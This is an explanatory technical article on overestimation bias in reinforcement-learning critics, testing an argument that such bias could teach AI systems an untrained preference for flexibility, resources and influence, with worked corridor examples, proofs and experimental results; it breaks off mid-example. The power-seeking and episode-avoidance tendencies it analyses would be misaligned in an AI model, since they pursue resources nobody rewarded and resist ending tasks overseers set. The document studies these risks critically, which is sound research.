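# Overestimated values at uncertain, option-rich states in reinforcement learning

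## Critics, value estimates and the argument in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Many of these systems contain a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, or from an action in that situation. The rest of the system learns to favour whatever the critic scores highly, so errors in the critic lead to errors in behaviour. One such error is overestimation, which occurs when the estimates are noisy and the training procedure takes the highest of them, making the result too high on average.

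Overestimation would do little harm if it were the same in every state. But it may be larger in states that the system has seldom tried and that leave many actions open, and those states may often be the ones that offer flexibility, resources or influence. Training could then lead the system to favour flexibility and resources, a preference that nobody wrote into the reward and that the task does not justify. Whether this happens depends on details of how critics learn.

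### A corridor with one reward

Murphy (2024) uses an example small enough to solve by hand in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. A corridor has three squares, s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom, with an exit above s1 and another below s3. Entering the lower exit gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the episode.

The square is the state, meaning the situation the system is in. The actions are up and down, and the payment after each move is the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

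G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going straight down from s1 yields rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. With γ = 0, only the last move before the exit would have any value. With γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches the lower exit would be worth 1, so shorter routes would not have higher values than longer ones.

The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when policy π picks every action. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and following π afterwards. V∗ and Q∗ are the same quantities under the best possible policy, so V∗(s) is the largest of the Q∗(s, a) over the available actions. The table gives V∗ and Q∗ for the corridor with γ = 0.9. Its last column gives the value of each square under a policy that picks each action by a fair coin toss.

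| State | Q∗, up | Q∗, down | V∗ | Vπ, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| s2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

### Learning the values from experience

A learning system starts without this table and has to fill it in from the moves it makes. The best-known procedure is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

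Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the bracketed term, the target minus the current estimate, is the temporal-difference error.

Murphy traces a run with α = 1 and every entry initially zero. In the first episode, the walker eventually steps from s3 into the lower exit, which sets Q(s3, down) to 1 and changes nothing else. In the second, a step from s2 to s3 sets Q(s2, down) to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, a step from s1 to s2 sets Q(s1, down) to 0.81, so the effect of the reward has spread back one square per episode.

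Bootstrapping means updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. Monte Carlo estimation instead waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return. Monte Carlo targets contain no estimates, but they vary a great deal because each one adds up many chance events. Bootstrapped targets vary less and are available immediately, but any error in the next state's value carries over into them. Suppose Q(s3, down) were 1.3 when it should be 1. The same updates would then give s2 a value of 1.17 and s1 a value of 1.05, which are errors of 0.27 and 0.24 that come entirely from the error at s3.

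### Actor and critic

An agent with a finished Q table can simply take the action with the highest entry. This becomes difficult when there are too many actions to list, or when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a robot's joint. Actor-critic methods therefore train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates V or Q. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the critic provides a temporal-difference error that the actor uses to improve.

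Suppose the actor in the corridor still moves up or down with equal probability, and the critic has learned the last column of the table correctly. A step down from s2 gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.38, or about +0.22, and a step up gives 0.9 × 0.17 − 0.38, or about −0.22. The actor correctly makes down more likely and up less likely. No reward has arrived yet, so the signal comes entirely from the critic's estimates. If the estimate for s1 were far too high, the same rule would make the actor more likely to move up.

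The critic in this example learned the value of the policy in use, including its coin tosses. Q-learning instead estimates the value of the best policy, even while the system explores, because its target uses the maximum estimated value over next actions, whichever action the system takes. With a table of values, the estimates provably converge to the best policy's values if the system keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. SARSA, a closely related method, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the policy actually takes next, so it evaluates that policy.

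The distinction matters because the overestimation comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. A critic that only evaluates the current policy has no maximum in its target, but the actor still selects among noisy estimates. It shifts probability toward the actions with the highest estimates, and the critic then evaluates the shifted policy. The strength of this effect depends on the algorithm.

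### Random error, bias and relative bias

Suppose we train the same critic from scratch a thousand times, with a different random sample of moves each time, and the true value of s2 is 0.9. The critic's bias at s2 is the average of the thousand estimates minus 0.9, and its random error is the scatter of individual estimates around their average. For example, estimates of 0.7 and 1.1 are both wrong, but they average 0.9, so their bias is zero. Estimates of 1.0 and 1.4 have the same scatter but average 1.2, so their bias is +0.3.

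Symmetric, unbiased random error can lead an agent to choose the worse of two states in a single run, but it does so in fewer than half of all runs and does not favour any particular kind of state. A bias, by contrast, pushes the choice in the same direction in every run.

Even a bias need not alter behaviour. From s2 the walker can go up to s1, whose true value is 0.81, or down to s3, whose true value is 1. Neither move gives an immediate reward. If the critic overestimates both squares by 0.3, the walker compares 1.11 with 1.30 and correctly goes down, because the gap is still 0.19. If the critic overestimates s1 by 0.3 and s3 by only 0.05, the walker compares 1.11 with 1.05 and goes up. The choice reverses exactly when the bias at s1 exceeds the bias at s3 by more than 0.19. The difference between two states' biases is the relative bias, and the argument about flexibility and resources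 depends on it rather than on the overall level of overestimation.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016) that uniformly overestimated values preserve the preferences between actions, so there is no reason to expect a worse policy from them. They add that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. They studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. DQN still played Pong optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as the estimates climbed steeply. This is good evidence that overestimation can damage a policy, but it does not show which states were overestimated, because the published curves average the estimates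 over all the states visited.

An overestimate that is equal across all the states where the episode continues still biases the choice against ending it. The target for a move that ends the episode consists of reward alone, since nothing follows the move and implementations set the value of a terminal state to zero. From s3, going down ends the episode and is worth exactly 1. Going up leads to s2, and if the critic overestimates every square by 0.3, that move has an estimated value of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the walker turns away from the exit.

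### The argument in five premises

The case for a learned leaning toward flexibility and resources needs five things to be true.

1. Taking the best of several noisy estimates inflates the value of a state. (The technical name is maximization bias.)
2. The inflation is larger at states that are poorly sampled and option-rich. A state is poorly sampled if the system has tried its actions so seldom that their estimated values have large errors, and option-rich if many distinct courses of action remain open from it.
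3. Experience does not remove the inflation before it has shaped the policy.
4. The inflated states are those that give flexibility, resources or influence.
5. The methods that developers use to train capable systems have this flaw, despite the known remedies.

The claim that maximizing inflates value is the safest of these, because it is a matter of statistics. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, a theoretical paper from 2021, shows that if the errors in the starting table average zero, the expected estimates never fall below the true values at any later step. The paper also comes close to the claim about options. It includes a remark that where states differ in how many actions they allow, a system that explores by following its current estimates tends to choose the actions with the larger bias, which is an effect of relative bias. However, the paper has no experiment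 to support this remark, and the harm it describes is poor exploration and slower convergence, a weaker result than a permanently distorted policy.

Overestimation depends on noise as well as the number of actions. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), which proposes a method for tuning the bias up or down, predicts more overestimation in highly stochastic regions and argues that this can help when those regions are also valuable, because it leads the system to explore them. Its test problem has a state with eight actions, each giving a random reward around a common average. When that average was low enough that the state was worth avoiding, all the methods compared still reached the optimal policy, and Double Q-learning, a variant with two sets of estimates, reached it fastest. So in that problem the overestimation slowed learning and then went away, which counts against premise 3.

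The same correction happens in the corridor. The walker starts with the earlier estimates, which are too high by 0.3 at s1 and 0.05 at s3, and continues Q-learning with α = 1. It goes up from s2 and comes back down twice. After these four extra moves, the estimate for going up from s2 has dropped from 1.00 to 0.81, below the 0.945 for going down, so the walker heads for the exit. This is corrective feedback, in which new experience lowers an overestimate because the policy visited the overestimated state and received less than the critic predicted. Anyone who argues that experience fails to remove the inflation has to explain what blocks or outruns this process. Possible explanations are easy to imagine, such as a system that learns from a fixed set of old data and cannot gather new experience, but each one limits the argument to fewer systems.

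The link from inflated states to resources and influence concerns the world more than the learning algorithm. Having many actions is different from having much power. A vending machine offers forty choices and no influence, while a trading program may represent a large bank balance as a single number and have only two actions available. The premise holds only if the states that critics overvalue coincide, more often than chance would predict, with states that are useful for many purposes. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of a state's average optimal value over many possible reward functions, is one way to define "useful for many purposes" precisely. Observing that a trained system gathers resources would not establish the premise, because resources and open options are often worth having and a critic with no errors would also score them highly.

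Methods against overestimation have existed since 2010, when van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, but recent work suggests that they have not solved the problem, at least for large sets of actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) compared existing methods while varying the number of actions, and found that Double Q-learning and one other method underestimated values while the rest still overestimated them. The paper's own method was unbiased, but it depends on a parameter whose best setting grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. The method underestimates if the parameter is too low and overestimates if it is too high. These results come from small test problems, and they don't establish whether the critics behind capable systems overestimate values, or whether such systems have critics of this kind at all.

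If all five premises held, systems trained on different tasks would share a tendency to keep options open and accumulate resources, beyond what any of the tasks rewarded. Changing the reward function would not reliably fix this, because the error would be in the value estimates. An outside observer could easily mistake the behaviour for strategic reasoning about the usefulness of power. The tendency could also be measured in a way that strategic reasoning cannot. The critic's predictions should exceed the actual returns at option-rich states, and by a wider margin than elsewhere. A better estimator, trained on the same task with the same reward, should weaken the preference for those states.

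The consequences for the argument depend on which premise is false. If experience corrects the overestimates in time, the resulting bias lasts for only part of training. If overvalued states have no special connection with resources, the errors are scattered across the system's environment and make it less competent, but they don't make it seek power. If developers train capable systems by methods without this flaw, the argument applies to little beyond textbook algorithms.

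## Why the best of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose a state offers two actions, a and b, each truly worth 1. The critic's estimate of each action is wrong by 0.2, upward or downward with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate therefore equals 1 on average. The errors can combine in four equally likely ways, and in each case Q-learning takes the higher estimate as the value of the state.

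| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average: 1.0 | Average: 1.0 | Average: 1.1 |

The state is worth 1 whichever of the two actions the agent takes, and each action's estimate is unbiased. But the state's estimated value is the larger of the two estimates, which averages 1.1. The larger estimate is too high if either one is too high, but too low only if both are too low.

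The excess depends on how close the actions are in value. If b is worth 0.9 instead of 1, the four maxima are 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8, which average 1.075. The excess over the best action's true value therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.075. For a gap of d, the excess is 0.1 − d/4. It reaches zero at d = 0.4 and stays there for larger gaps, because the highest possible estimate of b is then no higher than the lowest possible estimate of a. The inflation therefore comes from actions whose true values differ by less than the errors in their estimates.

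### The general inequality

The result holds for any number of actions and any kind of error. Write Q̂₁, …, Q̂ₙ for the estimates. However training turns out, the largest estimate is at least as large as Q̂ᵢ, whichever action i we pick. Averaging over all the ways training could turn out preserves this, so E[max Q̂ⱼ] ≥ E[Q̂ᵢ] for every i, including the action whose expected estimate is highest:

E[max Q̂ⱼ] ≥ max E[Q̂ⱼ]

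The two sides are equal only if one action always has the highest estimate. The left-hand side is what Q-learning uses on average, and the right-hand side is the true value of the best action if each estimate is unbiased.

This overestimation is a case of Jensen's inequality, as van Hasselt notes in *Double Q-learning* (2010). Under this inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. The maximum is convex because the entry-by-entry average of two lists of numbers has a maximum no higher than the average of the two lists' maxima.

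The proof does not require independent errors or a particular distribution, but the estimates must be unbiased for it to apply to true values. If a critic underestimates every action by 0.5 on average, the maximum can be too low.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler gave it in *Management Science* in 2006. In the lecture slides *Double Q-Learning*, Bhattacharyya explains it with the example of a company choosing among several projects. Finding out what each project is really worth would cost tens of millions of rupees, so the company pays consultants much less for estimates and picks the project with the highest one. If there are three equally good projects and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The company should therefore expect to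 be disappointed even if its consultants are unbiased.

The company is disappointed once, whereas bootstrapping spreads a critic's error to the values of earlier states.

### The size of the excess

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the excess for a simple case. They were studying Q-learning with neural networks and similar function approximators in place of a table. These generalize from the states the system has seen to states it hasn't, which leaves some error in the estimates. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that all n actions in a state have the same true value and that their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The expected excess of the maximum is then

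ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

To prove this, rescale each error to u = (error + ε)/2ε, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of the n rescaled errors is below x only if all n of them are, and this has probability xⁿ. The density of the largest is the derivative, nxⁿ⁻¹, so its mean is

∫₀¹ x · nxⁿ⁻¹ dx = n/(n + 1)

Undoing the rescaling gives 2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε, which equals ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.3, the excess is 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2. The target multiplies this by the discount factor, so with γ = 0.9 one update passes an expected error of 0.18 to the preceding state. In the corridor, the true values of neighbouring squares differ by only about 0.1.

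If the actions differ in value, the excess is between zero and this figure. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to this figure in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and near zero in game playing, where there are often few good moves.

Their most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is generally untrue of function approximators. If the critic's error is the same for every action in a state, so that the estimates of a and b are both 1.2 or both 0.8, the maximum averages exactly 1 and is not inflated. More generally, if two equally good actions have normal errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the expected excess is σ√((1 − ρ)/π). This is 0.56σ for independent errors but only 0.18σ at a correlation of 0.9. A neural network usually computes the values of all actions in a state from shared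 layers, so its errors are probably correlated, in which case the lemma may overestimate the excess.

Even so, Thrun and Schwartz found large overestimates in practice. They trained a simulated robot that had five movement actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision. With one type of network, the learned values frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in this task could exceed 1. These errors had built up over many updates.

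### A lower bound without independence

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result that holds for correlated errors too. Take one particular set of estimates for a state with m actions, all truly worth V. Suppose the errors e₁, …, eₘ add up to zero, so that the estimates are right on average across the actions, and suppose the mean of the squared errors is C, with C greater than zero. Then the highest estimate is at least

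V + √(C/(m − 1))

Their proof is by contradiction, but there is a shorter one. Let M be the largest error. M is positive, because the errors cancel and are not all zero. No error is above M. No error is below −(m − 1)M either, because the other m − 1 errors must cancel it and each of them is at most M. So for every action,

(M − eᵢ)(eᵢ + (m − 1)M) ≥ 0

When we multiply this out and sum over all m actions, the terms linear in eᵢ cancel because the errors add up to zero. This leaves m(m − 1)M² − mC ≥ 0, so M ≥ √(C/(m − 1)).

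The bound holds for any errors that meet the conditions, whatever their source. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this without any randomness. For each of ten equally good actions, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a limited number of sampled states, using different states for each action. The fitted curves were wrong in different places, and their maximum was above the true value almost everywhere.

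The bound falls as the number of actions grows, although more actions usually mean more overestimation. The table compares the bound for C = 1 with the average excess for independent normal errors of standard deviation 1.

| Number of actions | Lower bound, errors that cancel | Average excess, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 2.25 |

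The bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors that the conditions allow. With ten actions, nine estimates are too high by 0.33 and one is too low by 3. The low estimate accounts for most of the squared error but doesn't affect the maximum. With more actions, the positive errors that balance it can be smaller, so the bound falls. Independent errors almost never form this pattern, and their typical excess rises with more actions because each one is another chance for an estimate to land far above the true value.

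For two actions, the bound is higher than the average for independent errors, because two errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of 1 must be +1 and −1, whereas two independent errors often have the same sign.

These results concern a single maximum over a given set of estimates. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the overestimation across a whole run of Q-learning in a small problem with noisy rewards. The bound holds for any exploration rule that tries the actions often enough, and it shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

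### Measurements in roulette and Atari games

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, where the rewards are very noisy. The player can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away, which is worth exactly $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. All bets lead back to the same table, so the target for each one includes the maximum estimated value over all 171 actions. Q-learning updated each action once per trial, with a discount factor of 0.95. After 100,000 trials, its estimates for the bets, averaged over ten runs, were between $22.63 and $22.67 and were making little progress toward the true values. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64.

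The estimates of the different bets are nearly identical, so there is almost no relative bias among them. Walking away ends the episode, so it has no future value to overestimate and stays at $0. A player who followed these estimates would never leave the table. The corridor example had the same aversion to ending an episode, but its overestimates were assumed, while those in roulette come from maximizing over noisy results. Q-learning had updated every bet 100,000 times, so a shortage of data did not cause the overestimates.

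The versions of the Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues used were deterministic, so any errors had to come from the network and from incomplete learning. They trained DQN on each game for 200 million frames and plotted six games in detail, with six random seeds for each. At regular intervals during training, the agent played for 125,000 steps while they averaged its highest action value over the states it visited. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return it obtained from each visited state. If the critic is unbiased, the average estimate at the end of training should match the average return.

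DQN's value estimates consistently ended much higher than the actual returns. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores began to fall when the overestimation set in. Q-learning with neural networks can become unstable for other reasons, so this timing does not prove that overestimation caused the drop. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore trained a second agent, Double DQN, with the same settings except for the target, which used one network to select the next action and another to evaluate it. Its estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and its learning was far more stable. Across 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5% of a human tester's with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. This is strong evidence that overestimation caused much of DQN's instability and lower scores.

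The returns in this comparison come from the best policy, but the estimates come from many stages of training, so only the end of each curve is comparable with the returns. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing each prediction with the return that followed it in the same episode. The measurements were taken throughout training on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game and almost no random exploration. Double DQN still overestimated, even though it was designed to reduce this error.

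Methods that keep the plain maximum show the same pattern. *QSIM* (2026) tested QMIX on combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. QMIX trains a team of agents with a joint value for their combined actions. Its estimates exceeded the actual discounted returns, and the gap grew substantially during training.

### Critics without an explicit maximum

Actor-critic methods often compute targets from the values of the actions the actor would take next, without taking a maximum. If the actor never changed, zero-mean errors in those values would do little harm. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the effect of such errors by adding zero-mean noise to the next state's values when computing targets. With a maximum in the target, the estimates settled above the optimal values. A target that averages over the policy's actions also averages the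 noise, so the noise adds no systematic error.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions, repeatedly adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes this as approximating the maximum.

A small example shows how one update to the actor creates an overestimate. Let x and y be small changes to the forces on two joints of a robot arm. The arm's current action has a true value of 5, and the critic estimates it correctly. Nearby actions have a true value of 5 + x, so the force on the second joint doesn't matter. The critic's estimate is 5 + x + 0.75y, which wrongly increases with that force. A step of length 0.1 in the direction that most increases the true value would give x = 0.1 and y = 0. The actor instead moves in the direction that most increases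 the critic's estimate, and a step of the same length gives x = 0.08 and y = 0.06. The critic's estimate for this new action is 5.125, while its true value is 5.08.

| Action reached by following | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| the critic | 5.125 | 5.08 |
| the true values | 5.10 | 5.10 |

The critic overestimates the value of the actor's new action by 0.045. If the critic's error had the opposite sign, its estimate would be 5 + x − 0.75y, the actor would move to y = −0.06, and the critic would again overestimate by 0.045. The two possible errors average to zero, but in each case the actor moves in the direction that makes the error an overestimate.

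Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version. Let π₁ be the policy after a small step that follows the critic, and π₂ the policy after an equally long step that follows the true values. Write Q̂ for the critic's estimate and Q for the true value, both averaged over states. The true value here means the return from taking the new policy's action once and then continuing with the old policy. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

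Q̂(π₁) ≥ Q̂(π₂) ≥ Q(π₂) ≥ Q(π₁)

The first inequality holds because π₁ moved in the direction in which the critic's estimates rise fastest, so if the step is small enough, no other step of the same length reaches a higher estimate. The last inequality holds for the same reason, applied to the true values. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate π₂ on average. Together, the inequalities imply that the critic's estimate of π₁ is at least as high as its true value. In the robot example, the chain is 5.125 ≥ 5.10 ≥ 5.10 ≥ 5.08.

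The middle assumption matters most because a critic that already underestimates values by a wide margin can still underestimate them after the actor's step. The proof also assumes a deterministic actor and small steps of equal length. Without equal lengths, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stronger condition that the critic is right on average for every policy along an initial stretch of the path toward π₂. The result is an average over states, so it doesn't show which states the critic overestimates most.

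Fujimoto and colleagues then measured DDPG on two simulated tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During a million steps of training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. The episodes followed the current policy and started from states in the replay buffer, which stores past experience. The critic clearly overestimated values in both tasks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) reports a similar comparison on newer versions of such tasks, using 25 episodes and five random seeds. DDPG noticeably overestimated values in most of those tasks.

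Another experiment on Hopper by Fujimoto and colleagues supports the explanation that the actor has the same effect as taking a maximum. They varied how quickly they updated the target network, a copy of the critic that supplies the values for the targets. With a fixed actor, the estimates converged similarly at every speed, although they were more volatile without a slowly updated copy. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast target network updates made the estimates diverge.

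Many newer methods use an actor that chooses actions at random but favors those the critic rates highly, so their targets contain a softened maximum. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) uses the critic's uncertainty to derive an upper limit on the resulting overestimation, assuming that the critic's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) compared several methods on tasks with both discrete and continuous actions and found a much larger positive bias in the methods built on SAC, a popular method with a random actor. Most of those with deterministic actors and clipped targets had small or negative biases. The paper attributes the difference partly to errors in the actor, which add to the target's bias and which the paper's theorem does not cover.

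An overestimate in a trained critic may also have little to do with maximization. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can correct a robot during training. On five real-robot tasks, the critic's estimates exceeded the actual returns by between 0.019, for picking up an object, and 0.114, for an insertion task. The paper attributes this to training that passes the reward for eventual success back to the poor moves made before the person stepped in. The measurements cover only the parts of successful, human-corrected episodes that the paper's method had flagged as poor, where overestimation is especially likely.

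## How the error depends on data, on the number of options and on the length of the future

Premise 2 combines uncertainty with a large number of options, but the two don't always occur together. A state may have one action that the system has hardly ever tried, or fifty actions that it has tried thousands of times. Each property can be varied separately in a small calculation, and each affects the bias differently.

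### Forty visits shared among two actions or eight

Suppose a system has visited two states 40 times each. One state offers two actions and the other offers eight. Within each state, all the actions are equally good and the system has tried them equally often. The critic estimates each action's value by averaging the returns that followed it, and each return has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

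The average of m such returns has a standard error of σ/√m. In the two-action state, each action has 20 samples, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.22σ. The higher of two independent standard normal draws averages 0.56, so the state's estimated value is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 0.13σ. In the eight-action state, each action has only 5 samples, so the standard error is 0.45σ. The highest of eight draws averages 1.42, which makes the bias about 0.64σ.

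The bias is five times as large with eight actions as with two. Taking the maximum over more estimates increases it by a factor of 2.5, and having a quarter as many samples for each estimate doubles it.

| Actions | Samples of each | Average of the highest standard normal draw | Bias of the state's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.13σ |
| 4 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.33σ |
| 8 | 5 | 1.42 | 0.64σ |
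| 20 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.32σ |
| 40 | 1 | 2.16 | 2.16σ |

The value of the eight-action state is overestimated by 0.51σ more than that of the two-action state, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An agent that compares them will therefore prefer the eight-action state on average, even if every action there is worse by 0.5σ.

The bias shrinks slowly with more data, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The eight-action state would need about 1,020 visits to bring its bias down to that of the two-action state after 40 visits.

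*ADDQ* proves the same dependence for a full run of Q-learning. With k equally good actions and n episodes, the bias is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. The √k comes from dividing the episodes among more actions, and the √(log k) comes from the extra draws. The bias in a real run is also larger than in the table. If the learning rate is one over the number of visits, the estimate for the move into the state is the average of every maximum since training began, including early ones based on very few samples. When the bias of the maximum falls as 1/√n, the average of all maxima so far has about twice the bias of the latest one.

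The paper illustrates the danger with a start state from which the agent can go left or right, each leading to its own set of actions with noisy rewards. Suppose the left side has two actions, each with an average reward of 0.1, the right side has eight, each with an average of −0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 40 visits to each side, divided evenly among its actions, the highest estimate averages 0.23 on the left and 0.54 on the right. On average, the highest estimate remains larger on the right, the worse side, until each side has had about 260 visits.

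Dividing the visits evenly also keeps the bias low. When the 40 visits to the two-action state are split 20 to 20, the bias is 0.13σ. It rises to 0.19σ with a split of 35 to 5 and to 0.40σ with a split of 39 to 1. These figures assume that the split was fixed in advance. They are only approximate for a system that mostly tries the action with the highest estimate, because its earlier results affect how it divides its visits.

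### A clearly best action

All the figures so far depend on the actions being equally good. If one of the eight actions is better than the others by σ, still with five samples of each, the bias drops from 0.64σ to 0.07σ. If it is better by 2σ, the bias is less than 0.001σ, because a worse action almost never gets the highest estimate.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) studies the same effect for two actions whose value estimates each have a standard error of 1. The bias is 0.56 when the actions are equally good, 0.20 when their true values differ by 1, and less than 0.01 when they differ by 3.

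The bias therefore depends on the number of near-equal options, meaning actions whose true values differ by less than the errors in their estimates. This is why Thrun and Schwartz expected larger overestimates in navigation than in games. A chess position with thirty legal moves and one winning move has little maximization bias once the estimates are good enough to pick out the winning move. Whether actions are near-equal also depends on the amount of data, since a gap of σ is easy to miss with five samples per action but not with five hundred. With a fixed gap, the bias eventually falls much faster than one over the square root of the number of visits.

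This weakens premise 2 for states that are flexible in the everyday sense. A large sum of money is useful because it can buy different things for people with different aims. For a single aim, one purchase may be far better than the others, and then the number of things for sale adds almost nothing to the bias.

### Errors that the actions share

An error that all the actions in a state share adds no bias if it averages zero. If the errors of the eight actions have correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of their variance is specific to individual actions, and the bias is 0.64σ√(1 − ρ). The bias is therefore 0.45σ when ρ = 0.5 and 0.20σ when ρ = 0.9.

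Actions that lead to the same place tend to share errors. If forty buttons all open the same door, an error in the estimated value of the room behind it enters all forty estimates equally. Errors are more independent when actions lead to different places, so a state with many distinct courses of action should have a larger bias than a state with the same number of near-duplicates. This supports premise 2 in the sense that matters for flexibility.

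The critic's design also affects the error. Thrun and Schwartz used a separate function approximator for each of their robot's five actions, so the errors were closer to independent than they would be in a single network with shared layers. This may partly explain their very large overestimates.

Waltz and Okhrin simulated correlated errors with two actions and 100 samples of each. Correlation between the actions reduced the bias of the maximum, as the formula predicts. Correlation between successive samples of the same action increased the bias, and this effect was much stronger. With a correlation of 0.75 between successive samples, 100 samples carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the bias is 2.6 times as large. Bootstrapping produces this kind of correlation because successive targets for an action use nearly the same estimate of the next state. The number of visits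 can therefore overstate how well a state has been sampled.

### A poorly sampled state with one action

With a single action, there is nothing to maximize over. The estimate may be far off, but if the samples are unbiased, it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The proof in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* compares Q-learning with an imaginary version whose target uses the estimate of the truly best next action, even when another action has a higher estimate. If the starting errors average zero, the imaginary version remains unbiased. Each Q-learning update exceeds the imaginary version's update by an amount proportional to the gap between the highest estimate and the estimate of the best action. This gap is never negative, and it is always zero when there is only one action. In the paper's example with one state and one action, the two versions coincide.

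The noise at such a state can still inflate the value of an earlier one. For example, a junction might have eight corridors, each ending in a room with a single action that the system has tried five times. All the maximization bias arises at the junction, which takes the highest of the eight noisy room values. The number of actions in one state is therefore a poor guide to the bias, because the relevant alternatives may lie several moves ahead.

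### Starting values can reverse the effect

In the calculation with 40 visits, each estimate was a plain average of its samples. Q-learning instead starts each estimate at an initial value and moves it part of the way toward each new target. The estimate for a rarely tried action therefore stays close to its initial value, which can affect the error more than taking the maximum does.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. On average, an estimate has moved 41% of the way from 0 to the true value after 5 samples, and 88% after 20. The table gives the average estimated value of each state after 40 visits divided evenly among its options, with noise of standard deviation 1.

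| True value of every action | State with two actions | State with eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −0.15 |

When the true value is 1, the critic underestimates the eight-action state and is nearly correct about the two-action state, so the agent avoids the state with more options. When the true value is −1, having few samples and taking the maximum over actions both push the estimate up, and the eight-action state has a bias of 0.85.

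Premise 2 therefore doesn't hold for every poorly sampled state. It fails early in training if the initial values are well below the true ones, as they would be for a system that starts at zero and collects positive rewards. With a neural network, the initial value of an unfamiliar state depends on how the network generalizes from familiar ones, so it could be too high or too low. Thrun and Schwartz suggested using this generalization to counter overestimation, by building function approximators that predict low values wherever data are sparse.

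A constant learning rate also limits how far extra data can reduce the error. The estimate gives recent samples more weight than old ones, so its noise never disappears. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate ends up as noisy as an average of 19 samples, however often the system tries the action. If the system keeps trying all the actions equally often, the bias stays at 0.33σ in a state with eight actions and 0.13σ in a state with two.

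### Eight losing bets

A textbook example by Sutton and Barto combines several of these factors. Waltz and Okhrin reran it and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. An agent starts in state A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it receives no reward and arrives in state B, where it can choose among eight actions. Each ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, going left yields −0.1 on average, so the agent should always go right.

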